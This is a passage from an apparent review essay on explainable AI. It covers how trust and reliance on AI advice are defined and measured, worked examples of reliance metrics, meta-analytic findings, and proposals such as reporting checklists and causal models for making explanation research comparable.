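Mayer and colleagues' definition also allows checking. It mentions monitoring, but requires only that the willingness to take a risk not depend on being able to monitor, so someone who would take the risk anyway can still check. The argument therefore depends on a sense of trust that includes not checking. The paper acknowledges that much of the experimental literature equates trust with appropriate reliance, which may require checking an explanation.

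Even in the last two senses, the conflict arises only if the same person has to trust and question the same thing at the same time. A loan officer could examine the explanations for her first 200 applications, find nothing wrong, and then stop examining them. Ferrario and Loi accept that early scrutiny can lead to more trust later, but only if it improves the system, and they want accuracy tests to confirm the improvement. *Attitudinal Tensions* focuses more on what happens afterwards. The officer may still see an explanation with every score, but if she no longer reads it critically, it won't help her notice when the model starts making new mistakes.

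Monitoring also comes in degrees, so the conflict may be a trade-off rather than an impossibility. Suppose the model makes five errors in every 100 applications and the officer checks ten of those applications at random. In every 200 applications, she will on average check one of the ten errors and miss the other nine. Checking more applications would catch more errors, but she would then trust the model less in Ferrario and Loi's sense.

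Some uses of explanations don't depend on the officer's attitude. A refused applicant can use one to contest the decision, and an investigator can use one to find out why a system failed. The conflict is most serious for a bank that wants its officers to accept the model's scores without hesitation but also relies on them to catch the model's mistakes. *Attitudinal Tensions* suggests giving the two jobs to different people. The officer could then follow the scores while a reviewer with more time, and no reason to defer to the model, examines the explanations.

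## How trust is measured and whether explanations raise it

To find out whether people trust a model, researchers either ask them or count how often they follow its advice, and often call either result "trust". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two such experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the model's prediction. Heatmaps and examples raised that percentage. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a questionnaire. Explanations improved people's understanding of the algorithm but had no effect on their trust. Both results could be right if explanations make people rely on a system more without changing how much they say they trust it.

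### Questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with several statements, and the researcher combines the ratings into one score. One example, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, is the 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. This is good evidence that the four statements measure something in common, though that could be a general liking for the system rather than trust.

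A combined trust score can also hide whether people trust the AI's accuracy, its intentions or both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust separately after participants discussed a decision with a conversational AI. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether they moved away from the experts' view and towards the AI's. That effect (0.21 on a standardised scale, p = 0.04) was less than half the size of the effect of their opinion before the conversation (0.48).

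### Measures of what people do

In most experiments on reliance, a person gives a first answer, receives the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

switch fraction = (answers changed to match the AI) ÷ (initial disagreements)

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

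weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone values a house at $200,000, the AI advises $240,000, and the person settles on $230,000. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the person had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

None of these measures takes into account whether the advice was any good. A weight of 0.75 is a fine result if the house sells for $235,000 and a poor one if it sells for $190,000. Researchers who want to know whether people rely on advice *appropriately* therefore separate right advice from wrong:

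over-reliance = (wrong advice followed) ÷ (all wrong advice)

under-reliance = (right advice rejected) ÷ (all right advice)

Schemmer and colleagues object that these measures blame the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway. If a loan officer has already decided to approve a bad loan and the model then recommends approving it, she counts as over-relying, although the advice did not change her mind. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and define two measures for the rest:

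relative AI reliance = (person wrong at first, AI right, person switches) ÷ (person wrong at first, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (person right at first, AI wrong, person holds firm) ÷ (person right at first, AI wrong)

The ideal score on both measures is 1. Schemmer and colleagues report them separately because they expect explanations to affect them differently. A persuasive explanation does no harm when the AI is right, but it can lead people to abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

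The drawback is that both measures require a first answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that many real decisions don't include one, and that people may stick to a first answer just because they gave it. A loan officer who normally sees the model's score when she opens the file may rely on it more than she would in an experiment that makes her give her own answer first.

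### One hundred decisions

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI. Those given explanation A always follow the advice, while those given explanation B follow the advice selectively.

| First answers | Cases | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 60 | Keep the right answer | Keep the right answer |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switch in all 20 | Switch in 12 |
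| Only the person right | 10 | Switch in all 10 | Hold firm in 8 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keep the wrong answer | Keep the wrong answer |

There are only two possible answers, so if the person and the AI are both wrong, they gave the same answer. The example assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

People end up right in 80 cases with both A (60 + 20) and B (60 + 12 + 8). With B, they agree with the AI in 84 cases: the 60 in which both were right, the 10 in which neither was, the 12 in which they rightly switched and the 2 in which they wrongly switched. The AI is wrong in 20 cases, and people with B follow it in 12 of them.

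| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | Neither |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 84% | A |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 47% | A |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 100% | 60% | B |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 0% | 10% | A |
| Relative AI reliance | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 | 0.8 | B |

From the same 100 decisions, a paper that defined trust as agreement could report that A builds more trust, one that counted how often people followed wrong advice could report that B prevents blind trust, and one that measured accuracy would find no difference. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can appear equally effective even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other makes them override it less.

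People with B can partly tell good advice from bad. They override the AI 16 times and are right 8 times, whereas random overrides would be right only a fifth of the time. People with A show no sign of this ability, but they do as well because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Someone who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does best by following it every time.

The tie in accuracy depends on this mix of cases. With a worse AI, there might be 10 cases in which only the AI was right and 20 in which only the person was. People shown A would then be right in 70 cases, while people shown B, switching and holding firm at the same rates as before, would be right in 60 + 6 + 16 = 82. With a better AI, those 10 and 20 cases might become 28 and 2, and people shown A would be right in 88 cases, compared with about 78 for people shown B. An experiment that uses a single mix of cases can therefore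 make either explanation look better, depending on the mix.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Neither explanation meets this standard, because the AI alone is right in 80 cases and people do no better with either explanation. People who always knew when to switch would be right in 90. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits such a shortfall into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. By that reasoning, people with A lose all 10 points because they can't tell good advice from bad, since they already follow the best policy for people who can't. Making them follow the AI less often without helping them judge its advice would lower their accuracy.

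### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of what it is. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, comparing people's final answers with the advice to see whether people followed it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Ten took the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also uses the answers people gave before seeing the advice. Two took the *dominance* view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental.

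The views differ most over cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. These cases count as over-reliance on the traditional view and as detrimental reliance on the dominance view, but are not counted on the appropriateness view. Ten of the 100 decisions are such cases, and they have a large effect on the result for explanation B.

| Definition of over-reliance | Result for B |
|---|---|
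| Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ cases in which only the person was right | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all initial disagreements | 2 ÷ 30 = 7% |

The middle definition is one minus relative self-reliance, and the last appears in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 60% and 7% for people who behaved identically.

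The studies also differed in which errors they could detect. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. An explanation that made people ignore the AI completely would get a perfect score for over-reliance, so a useless explanation could look effective in a study that reports only over-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Many of these interventions were not explanations. The helpful ones included second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer. The harmful ones included harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI. Explanations based on examples and on highlighted features had no explicit effect. The tally weights small and large experiments equally, and 20 of the 22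 studies used people without expertise in the task. The tally is reasonable evidence that common explanations don't reliably help novices, but it can't show how they affect professionals.

Even experiments on one kind of explanation have produced conflicting results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments that tested attributions for individual predictions. The attributions improved appropriate reliance in two, worsened it in two, and made no difference in one. The experiments also measured reliance differently. Buçinca and colleagues, who found a harmful effect, counted only how often people followed wrong advice, while others looked at both right and wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which surveys a larger literature, concludes that explanations rarely lead people to rely on AI appropriately, and that many studies found they made reliance worse.

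### Following more or following better

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them judge the AI's advice. Suppose people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and follow a share *a* of it at random. If the AI is right with probability *p*, Schoeffer and colleagues show that their expected accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, people who follow 60% of its advice will be right 56% of the time (0.48 + 0.08). If an explanation leads them to follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 74% (0.72 + 0.02), even though they still can't tell which advice is wrong. Their accuracy can't exceed the AI's 80% unless they can catch some of its errors.

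A recent experiment suggests that some reported benefits are of this kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received either a single combined recommendation or advice broken down by type of input, with or without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the combined advice and 3.8 points for the broken-down advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

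*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations with examples made people better at accepting correct AI advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. Relative AI reliance, which measures acceptance of correct advice, was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with explanations that only highlighted features (99% confidence interval). Relative self-reliance, which measures resistance to wrong advice, was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). The intervals are too wide to establish which effect was larger, and the two comparisons used different groups.

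Reasons can be persuasive even when they support a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on the assistant.

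| | Followed helpful assistant | Followed unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues call these percentages trust, but the percentages measure reliance. People learned which assistants to follow when they got feedback, but without it the assistants were about equally persuasive, despite their opposite records. The researchers also found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and that arguing for the truth gave an advantage only when people had been confident in their first answer. A chat about a physics puzzle resembles the reasons a language model gives when a user asks it to justify an answer, though it doesn't explain how a model works.

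The result about feedback is a problem for anyone who hopes users will learn from experience how much to trust a system. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### When ratings and behaviour come apart

Researchers could measure either trust or reliance if trust ratings closely predicted reliance. Schemmer and colleagues measured both. They asked 200 online workers to decide whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first without help and then with the AI's prediction. Half of the participants also saw the words that LIME had identified as most important to the prediction. The model was 86% accurate overall, but to study plenty of wrong advice, the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Participants didn't learn the correct answers for these reviews.

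| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who had been wrong accepted the AI's correction more often when they saw the highlights. The researchers would have missed this change if they had used only the questionnaire, which showed no effect. The change is borderline significant (p = 0.05), so it could be due to chance.

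Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would also have significantly lowered relative self-reliance. This seems too confident. Relative self-reliance fell by 2.4 points, and the reported test statistic implies that the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points, which would match the gain in relative AI reliance, to a rise of about 5. The experiment gives stronger evidence that ratings can fail to reflect a change in behaviour than that highlights help people judge advice.

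People's trust ratings can also change when their behaviour doesn't. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Scharowski and colleagues cite a similar result from Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

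Ratings and behaviour are still related, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour between participants. Stated reliance correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with whether they used the AI's explanations in their decisions. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. If this pattern is common, a company that judges its explanations by users' ratings might drop a feature that encourages people to check the facts.

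*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) interviewed students who reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and high trust in human experts but low reliance on them. The paper attributes this to social factors that made AI easier to use than a person, even though the students thought the experts knew more. Interviews are weak evidence of how often the students actually consulted either. But if the paper's account is right, an explanation that raised the students' trust in AI might have little effect on their use of it, because low trust was not limiting their use.

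### The average of 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 to test whether people trust more explainable systems more. The average correlation was 0.204 under a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same underlying correlation. It was 0.196 under a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to vary between studies. Squaring either figure gives about 0.04, so explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variance in trust.

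The paper describes the correlation as "moderate" in the abstract, "weak" and later "moderate" in the results section, and "low" in the conclusion. "Weak" fits the paper's own scale, where correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak and those from 0.3 to 0.5 are moderate. Someone who cites only the abstract will make the finding sound stronger than it is.

The studies' results also differed a great deal. I-squared, the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, was 78%. I-squared doesn't measure how large the differences were, but the variance of the true correlations does. It was about 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38, so a new study similar to these could find almost no relationship or a moderate one.

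Such variation is unsurprising, because the 90 studies differed in both the explanations they tested and how they measured trust. Thirty used methods such as SHAP and LIME, 25 used models that people can read directly, and 20 used visual techniques such as Integrated Gradients. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. An average across such different studies may not describe any of them. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 in half the studies, where explanations revealed sensible reasoning, and −0.1 in the other half, where they revealed faults, the average would be 0.2, and a designer who therefore expected a small gain in trust would be wrong in both situations.

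Also, more trust counts as the better result in this average, so the husky and wolf experiment, in which trust rightly fell, would be evidence against explainability.

A correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that didn't report statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers calculate for questionnaires with several items. Some of the 90 studies may therefore have compared people's ratings of a system's explainability with the same people's ratings of their trust in it. Anyone who likes a system may rate it highly on both, even if its explanations had no effect on them. An experiment that gives explanations to a randomly chosen half of participants avoids this problem.

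Still, the confidence interval for the random-effects average runs from 0.174 to 0.218, which suggests that explainability and trust are generally related in research of this kind, but not closely. These studies offer little support for the expectation that explanations alone will turn sceptical users into trusting ones.

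## Proposals for making claims comparable

The 90 studies behind Atf and Lewis's average correlation all used the words "trust" and "explainability", but they often had little else in common. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such studies comparable. Some want a shared terminology, others want papers to disclose more, and others want to test explanations against a common target.

### A shared vocabulary

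Palacio and colleagues wrote their 2021 handbook partly because of the history of research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that make a model give a wrong output. Researchers had published many defences without agreeing on what counted as an attack or what the attacker could know, and others soon broke many of them. Researchers then began to state such assumptions explicitly.

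Palacio and colleagues define "explanation", "explanans" and "interpretation", and ask the inventors of a method to state its inputs, its outputs, how it gets from one to the other, and whether the result has a causal meaning. They try this on LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes a diagnosis for images of bladder cancer and shows which part of the image goes with each word.

| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
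|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The model's input and prediction | The model's input and prediction | The model's internal activations |
| What comes out | Weights of a linear model | Weights of a linear model | An attention map for each word |
| What it means | A feature's influence near this case | A feature's average contribution | Roughly where the model attended while writing the word |
| Causal meaning | None | None | None |

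The comparison shows that only MDNet's maps come from inside the network, and it includes a warning not to treat any of the three outputs as causes. But it gives SHAP only one column, even though SHAP's credits depend on how the analyst treats absent features. Two papers could therefore use this vocabulary correctly and still report different quantities under the same name.

Dembinsky and colleagues adopted the handbook's terms in their 2025 review of automatic metrics. Two of them, Lucieri and Dengel, had also worked on the handbook, so their use of the terms is weak evidence of wider uptake. The review sorts metrics by seven desirable properties, including fidelity, continuity and parsimony. Another review that it lists uses twelve properties, and a third uses only faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Agreeing on what "explanans" means doesn't help anyone choose between these lists.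 The handbook defines an explanation as something that helps a person understand, but the metrics need no human participants, so a method could do well on them before anyone had checked whether it met that definition.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, aims to define the terms "once and for all". It recommends first comparing how the terms are currently used, then judging each proposed definition by agreed quality criteria. The comparison is feasible, but the criteria may be as hard to agree on as the definitions. Someone who wants a definition a computer can check will rank the proposals differently from someone who wants one that reflects what users need.

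### Reporting checklists

Researchers who follow a checklist can go on meaning different things, as long as they disclose what they mean. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for studies that use feature attribution:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display was processed
3. the reference
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
5. the path or sampling strategy
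6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. the approximation error and random seeds
8. whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case.

These items cover four of the five choices behind an attribution, but not the conservation rule, which matters for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation.

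Their sample report on a model that predicts loan defaults is only a paragraph long. The model is an ensemble of decision trees with 14 inputs, the reference is a set of 1,000 training records, and the software computes Shapley values exactly by replacement. The report includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so the method understates their joint effect. In the case of the refused loan applicant, readers would have known from the third item alone why two of the attributions ranked the figures differently.

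The sample report also shows that authors can fill in an item without making their results comparable. Under the ninth item, it gives an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is usually the average squared error when someone uses the attributions to predict how random noise will change the output. The output here is a probability of default, so the typical error would be √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. Readers can't judge whether that is good without figures for other methods under the same noise, and another paper could satisfy the item with a deletion or retraining test instead. The sample report, which the checklist's inventors wrote, also omits the stability measure that the item requires.

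None of the ten items covers who will read the attribution or why. Moshkovitz and colleagues put this first in their checklist, which is for explainability papers in general. They ask whether a paper:

- defines its goal precisely, in terms of the intended use and users
- makes a claim that some experiment could refute
- tests faithfulness in a way that suits the goal
- describes a concrete application
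- tests the method with people in the intended setting, or with a validated substitute.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague. Research on counterfactuals does well on the first point because it defines its target as the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the prediction. Papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" from a network often do badly on it because they don't define what a concept is. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five points, but cite earlier work that meets each one separately.

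This checklist covers more than Sarpong and Commey's, but in less detail. Two papers could both satisfy its faithfulness item with tests that rank the same methods in opposite orders. Moshkovitz and colleagues favour using several complementary tests, which would expose the conflict, much as reporting several classifiers does for chains of thought. Readers would still have to decide which test matters for their purpose.

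### A causal target

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that explanations have a correct answer to aim at, a causal model, and that researchers have hardly looked for it. A causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes, and probabilities for outside influences. With such a model, anyone can work out which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone changed a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

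Karimi sorts questions by the causal model they need. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, "How does the bank's model weigh income?" is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision. Sorting questions this way helps prevent mistakes. For example, closing an old account to pay off debt also shortens the applicant's credit history, an effect that a causal model of the applicant's finances would include but the scoring formula doesn't.

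Karimi also offers two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is enough to answer six core explainability questions correctly, and the second is that any different model gets at least one of them wrong. The first is close to true by definition, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one that the true causal model gives. The second assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is most of what needs to be proved. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which nobody has but which defines the limit of prediction. This comparison is a reasonable defence of the causal model as an ideal, but it isn't evidence that researchers who pursue the ideal will produce more comparable results.

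The loan formula is a useful test case because we know its complete causal model. We can therefore confirm that the table of contributions and the counterfactual about income are both true, and that the bank's letter is false. But the model doesn't determine which of the two true explanations the applicant should get, or which reference the table should use, because those choices depend on what the applicant wants to know.

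Karimi acknowledges that the true causal model is rarely available outside such examples. Several causal models often fit the same data. If debts and missed payments rise together, the data may not show whether debts lead to missed payments, missed payments lead to debts through late fees, or a hidden cause, such as losing a job, leads to both. In a neural network, by contrast, researchers can change any part of the computation and observe the effect, but nobody can understand a causal model with billions of parts. Someone has to group the parts into concepts, and two researchers may group them differently. Karimi recommends working with partial causal models and refining them with users.

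Palacio and colleagues deliberately allow explanations that aren't causal. For example, a bank can stop using a model that an audit finds unfair before anyone knows the cause. Karimi accepts that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns and biases, and that the causal knowledge required depends on the user's aim. Karimi's proposal is therefore most convincing for claims that changing something would change a result. Karimi also discusses the objection that people explain events in ways that causal models express poorly, for instance by asking what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently. Karimi replies that researchers could extend the models with higher-level concepts, but this work is unfinished.

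### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge express their test of agreement, which they call explanatory robustness, as a formula. The explanations that two methods give for the same prediction must be close:

d(A, φ(B)) < ε

A and B are the two explanations, φ converts B into the same format as A, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest acceptable distance. The methods must also give different explanations for sufficiently different predictions. Without this condition, two heatmap methods that always traced the outline of the object would pass because their heatmaps would always match.

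Schuster and Boge leave the choice of the threshold ε to the context. For the refused applicant, the attributions relative to the average approved applicant and relative to zero had a rank correlation of 0.4. If the distance d is one minus the correlation, d is 0.6. One paper could then set ε at 0.7 and report that the methods agree, while another could set it at 0.5 and report that they don't.

The criterion compares only methods with the same goal, so a disagreement between a method that explains a whole model and one that explains a single prediction doesn't count against either. How much this restriction helps depends on how strictly researchers interpret "same goal". Schuster and Boge interpret it broadly enough to compare SHAP, LIME and saliency maps on one prediction, although these methods may use different references and value functions. The methods may then disagree only because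 they compute different quantities. Under a very strict interpretation, the methods would have to share every choice, and they would agree because they compute the same thing. Agreement seems most informative when methods estimate the same quantity in different ways, as Integrated Gradients and a Shapley method with a common reference do for some simple models.

Schuster and Boge present no new experiments, and they leave open how strongly passing the criterion correlates with being correct. Koenen and Wright's simulations would be a good way to test this, because each feature's true contribution is known.

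### What people can do with an explanation

A different approach is to specify a task and measure whether explanations help people do it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three quantities that could be measured. Suppose loan officers get 80 of 100 decisions right without an explanation and 82 with it. Someone who optimally combined the explanation with the officers' own judgement would get 88 right.

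| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| The best result anyone could achieve with the explanation | 88 right |
| What the explanation could add to the officers' present decisions | 88 − 80 = 8 |
| What it did add | 82 − 80 = 2 |

If a study reported only the gain of 2, the explanation would look nearly useless. The other figures show that the explanation contains information the officers didn't use, so training or a clearer display might help. If the best possible result had been 82, redesigning the display would not have helped.

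None of these quantities measures faithfulness. A heatmap that marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, would score extremely well on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness may be unnecessary for someone who only has to decide whether to accept an output. It matters a great deal, however, to a developer who wants to repair the model.

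Experiments with people are expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest checking whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do a particular task and, if it does, using the metric instead. For example, if auditors find more of a model's faults when they use explanations that score well on stability, researchers who design tools for auditors could rely on stability scores. They would need new evidence before relying on those scores to design tools for loan applicants.

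Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) look at what users do after reading an explanation in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary decisions made with the help of an AI system, and catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that relied on them. The actions include opening a patient's record, phoning a pharmacist and talking to a caregiver. A developer can use the catalogue to write down which action a piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take it. The bank might predict that officers who see a score based mostly on debt will ask for recent account statements. If they don't, the explanation has failed at that purpose, even if the officers like it.

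The participants were responding to a picture of an interface, so the catalogue is better evidence of what they would want to do than of what they do at work. It also includes changes of belief as actions. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said they would probably trust the application more, and admitted that this was "not an active verb". A developer who listed "trust the application more" as the expected action would again be making an undefined claim about trust.

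Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. The methods' different graphical styles had confused pilot participants, so Zofia Frąckowiak, who ran the project for a master's thesis, redrew all the heatmaps in one style, which made the comparison fairer. ProtoPNet came first with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643.

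However, the ranking depended on whether respondents had experience of XAI methods. Those with experience favoured ProtoPNet, and those without it preferred ACE. Choices also correlated with the features people expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The survey is therefore evidence about plausibility but can't establish which method best describes the network. Stefanowski warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires and recommends pilot studies and additional questions to check people's answers.

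### Matching a question to a technique

Even a good explanation doesn't help users if it answers a question they didn't ask. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that people express their uncertainty in ordinary language, while explanation software usually offers a menu of techniques or a single technique that the developer chose. To choose well from a menu, users must already know which kind of question each technique answers. The right explanation also depends on why the user is asking. Two applicants turned down by a bank may both ask "Why was I refused?", but one may want to reapply and need a counterfactual, while the other may suspect discrimination and need a comparison with similar people whom the bank approved.

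Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model should read the user's question and pass it to a suitable technique, and they sketch a version for medical images with four techniques. Such a system could first ask the applicant what the explanation is for. But it would need a reliable list of which techniques answer which questions, and researchers still disagree about that. Users may also fail to notice when the system picks the wrong technique. Vlases and Morrison leave it to future studies to test whether users choose techniques badly and whether the language model would choose better.

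In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification with guidance on which explainability methods suit which objectives over an AI system's life. Its intended readers include researchers, policy makers and end users. ISO (2025) charges 204 Swiss francs for it, which few end users are likely to pay.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and a researcher claims that a new attribution method "gives faithful explanations that increase trust." To make this claim testable, the researcher has to specify what it leaves out.

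| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| What is explained | The gap between one applicant's score and the average score of approved applicants, for one fixed version of the network |
| Question answered | Which of the applicant's figures account for the gap, if absent figures take values from approved applicants' records? |
| Audience | The bank's loan officers |
| Property and test | Faithfulness: replacing the method's two top-ranked figures with approved applicants' values closes more of the gap than replacing KernelSHAP's top two |
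| Trust and its measure | An officer's attitude towards a recommendation: a rating from 0 to 100 of her willingness to depend on it, with a bonus at stake for good decisions |
| Comparison | Officers see, at random, the score alone, the score with the right table of contributions, or the score with another applicant's table |
| Result that would refute it | KernelSHAP's top two close at least as much of the gap; or the right table doesn't widen the difference between ratings of right and wrong recommendations more than the other applicant's table does |

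The officers would judge old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, and they would give their ratings before hearing the outcome.

The rewritten claim drops the word "increase" because more trust in a wrong recommendation would be a failure. Invented ratings for two methods show how much this matters.

| Officers see | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
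| Score alone | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Score and method A's table | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Score and method B's table | 72 | 68 | 4 |

If half of the recommendations are right, the average rating rises from 58.5 to 63 with method A and to 70 with method B. Both methods "increase trust", B more than A. But officers who see B's tables are worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than officers who see only the score, so B fails the rewritten test. A passes if showing officers another applicant's table doesn't produce the same improvement.

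The last condition tests the original sentence's implication that trust rises because the explanations are faithful. If officers' trust rises just as much when they see a table about someone else, the table's accuracy can't be the reason. A study with only two groups, one with explanations and one without, couldn't show this.

The new claim is much narrower than the old one and doesn't cover applicants, other banks or the network's next version. Another team could test faithfulness by retraining the network and get the opposite ranking, but readers of both papers could tell that the teams had asked different questions. Wang's separation of prediction, rationale generation and explanation similarly helps readers distinguish claims about human decisions.

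### Whether the words should have fixed meanings

Some researchers think several meanings are legitimate because users differ. Gilpin and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations should be defined by the full range of their functions and audiences. A single definition that suited both the passenger and the court in their self-driving car example would probably be too vague to test. Schuster and Boge likewise take a "strongly pluralist stance". This is a strong objection to giving each term a single, permanent definition, but only a weak objection to checklists, because authors can state that they mean an explanation for loan officers without denying that courts need another kind.

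Another objection is that definitions should follow successful methods, as they did in deep learning, where people built networks that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions kept getting more accurate, whereas explainability has no such signal. The reply is convincing, but it supports only part of their programme. Deep learning researchers could see progress because they shared tasks and tests, such as large sets of labelled photographs, and they did not need an agreed theory of learning. Explainability researchers may likewise need common tasks more urgently than a formal definition of "explanation".

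Critics also worry that settling the terms early would exclude useful work. They argue that many current methods may be so flawed that building a theory around them would waste effort, and that quick experiments can help practitioners sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that researchers can set goals and tests without committing to any existing method, and they don't call for a pause in inventing new ones. They also exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The exemption is sensible, but their need for it suggests that the worry is justified, since a reviewer who demanded a user study from every paper would reject much of that research.

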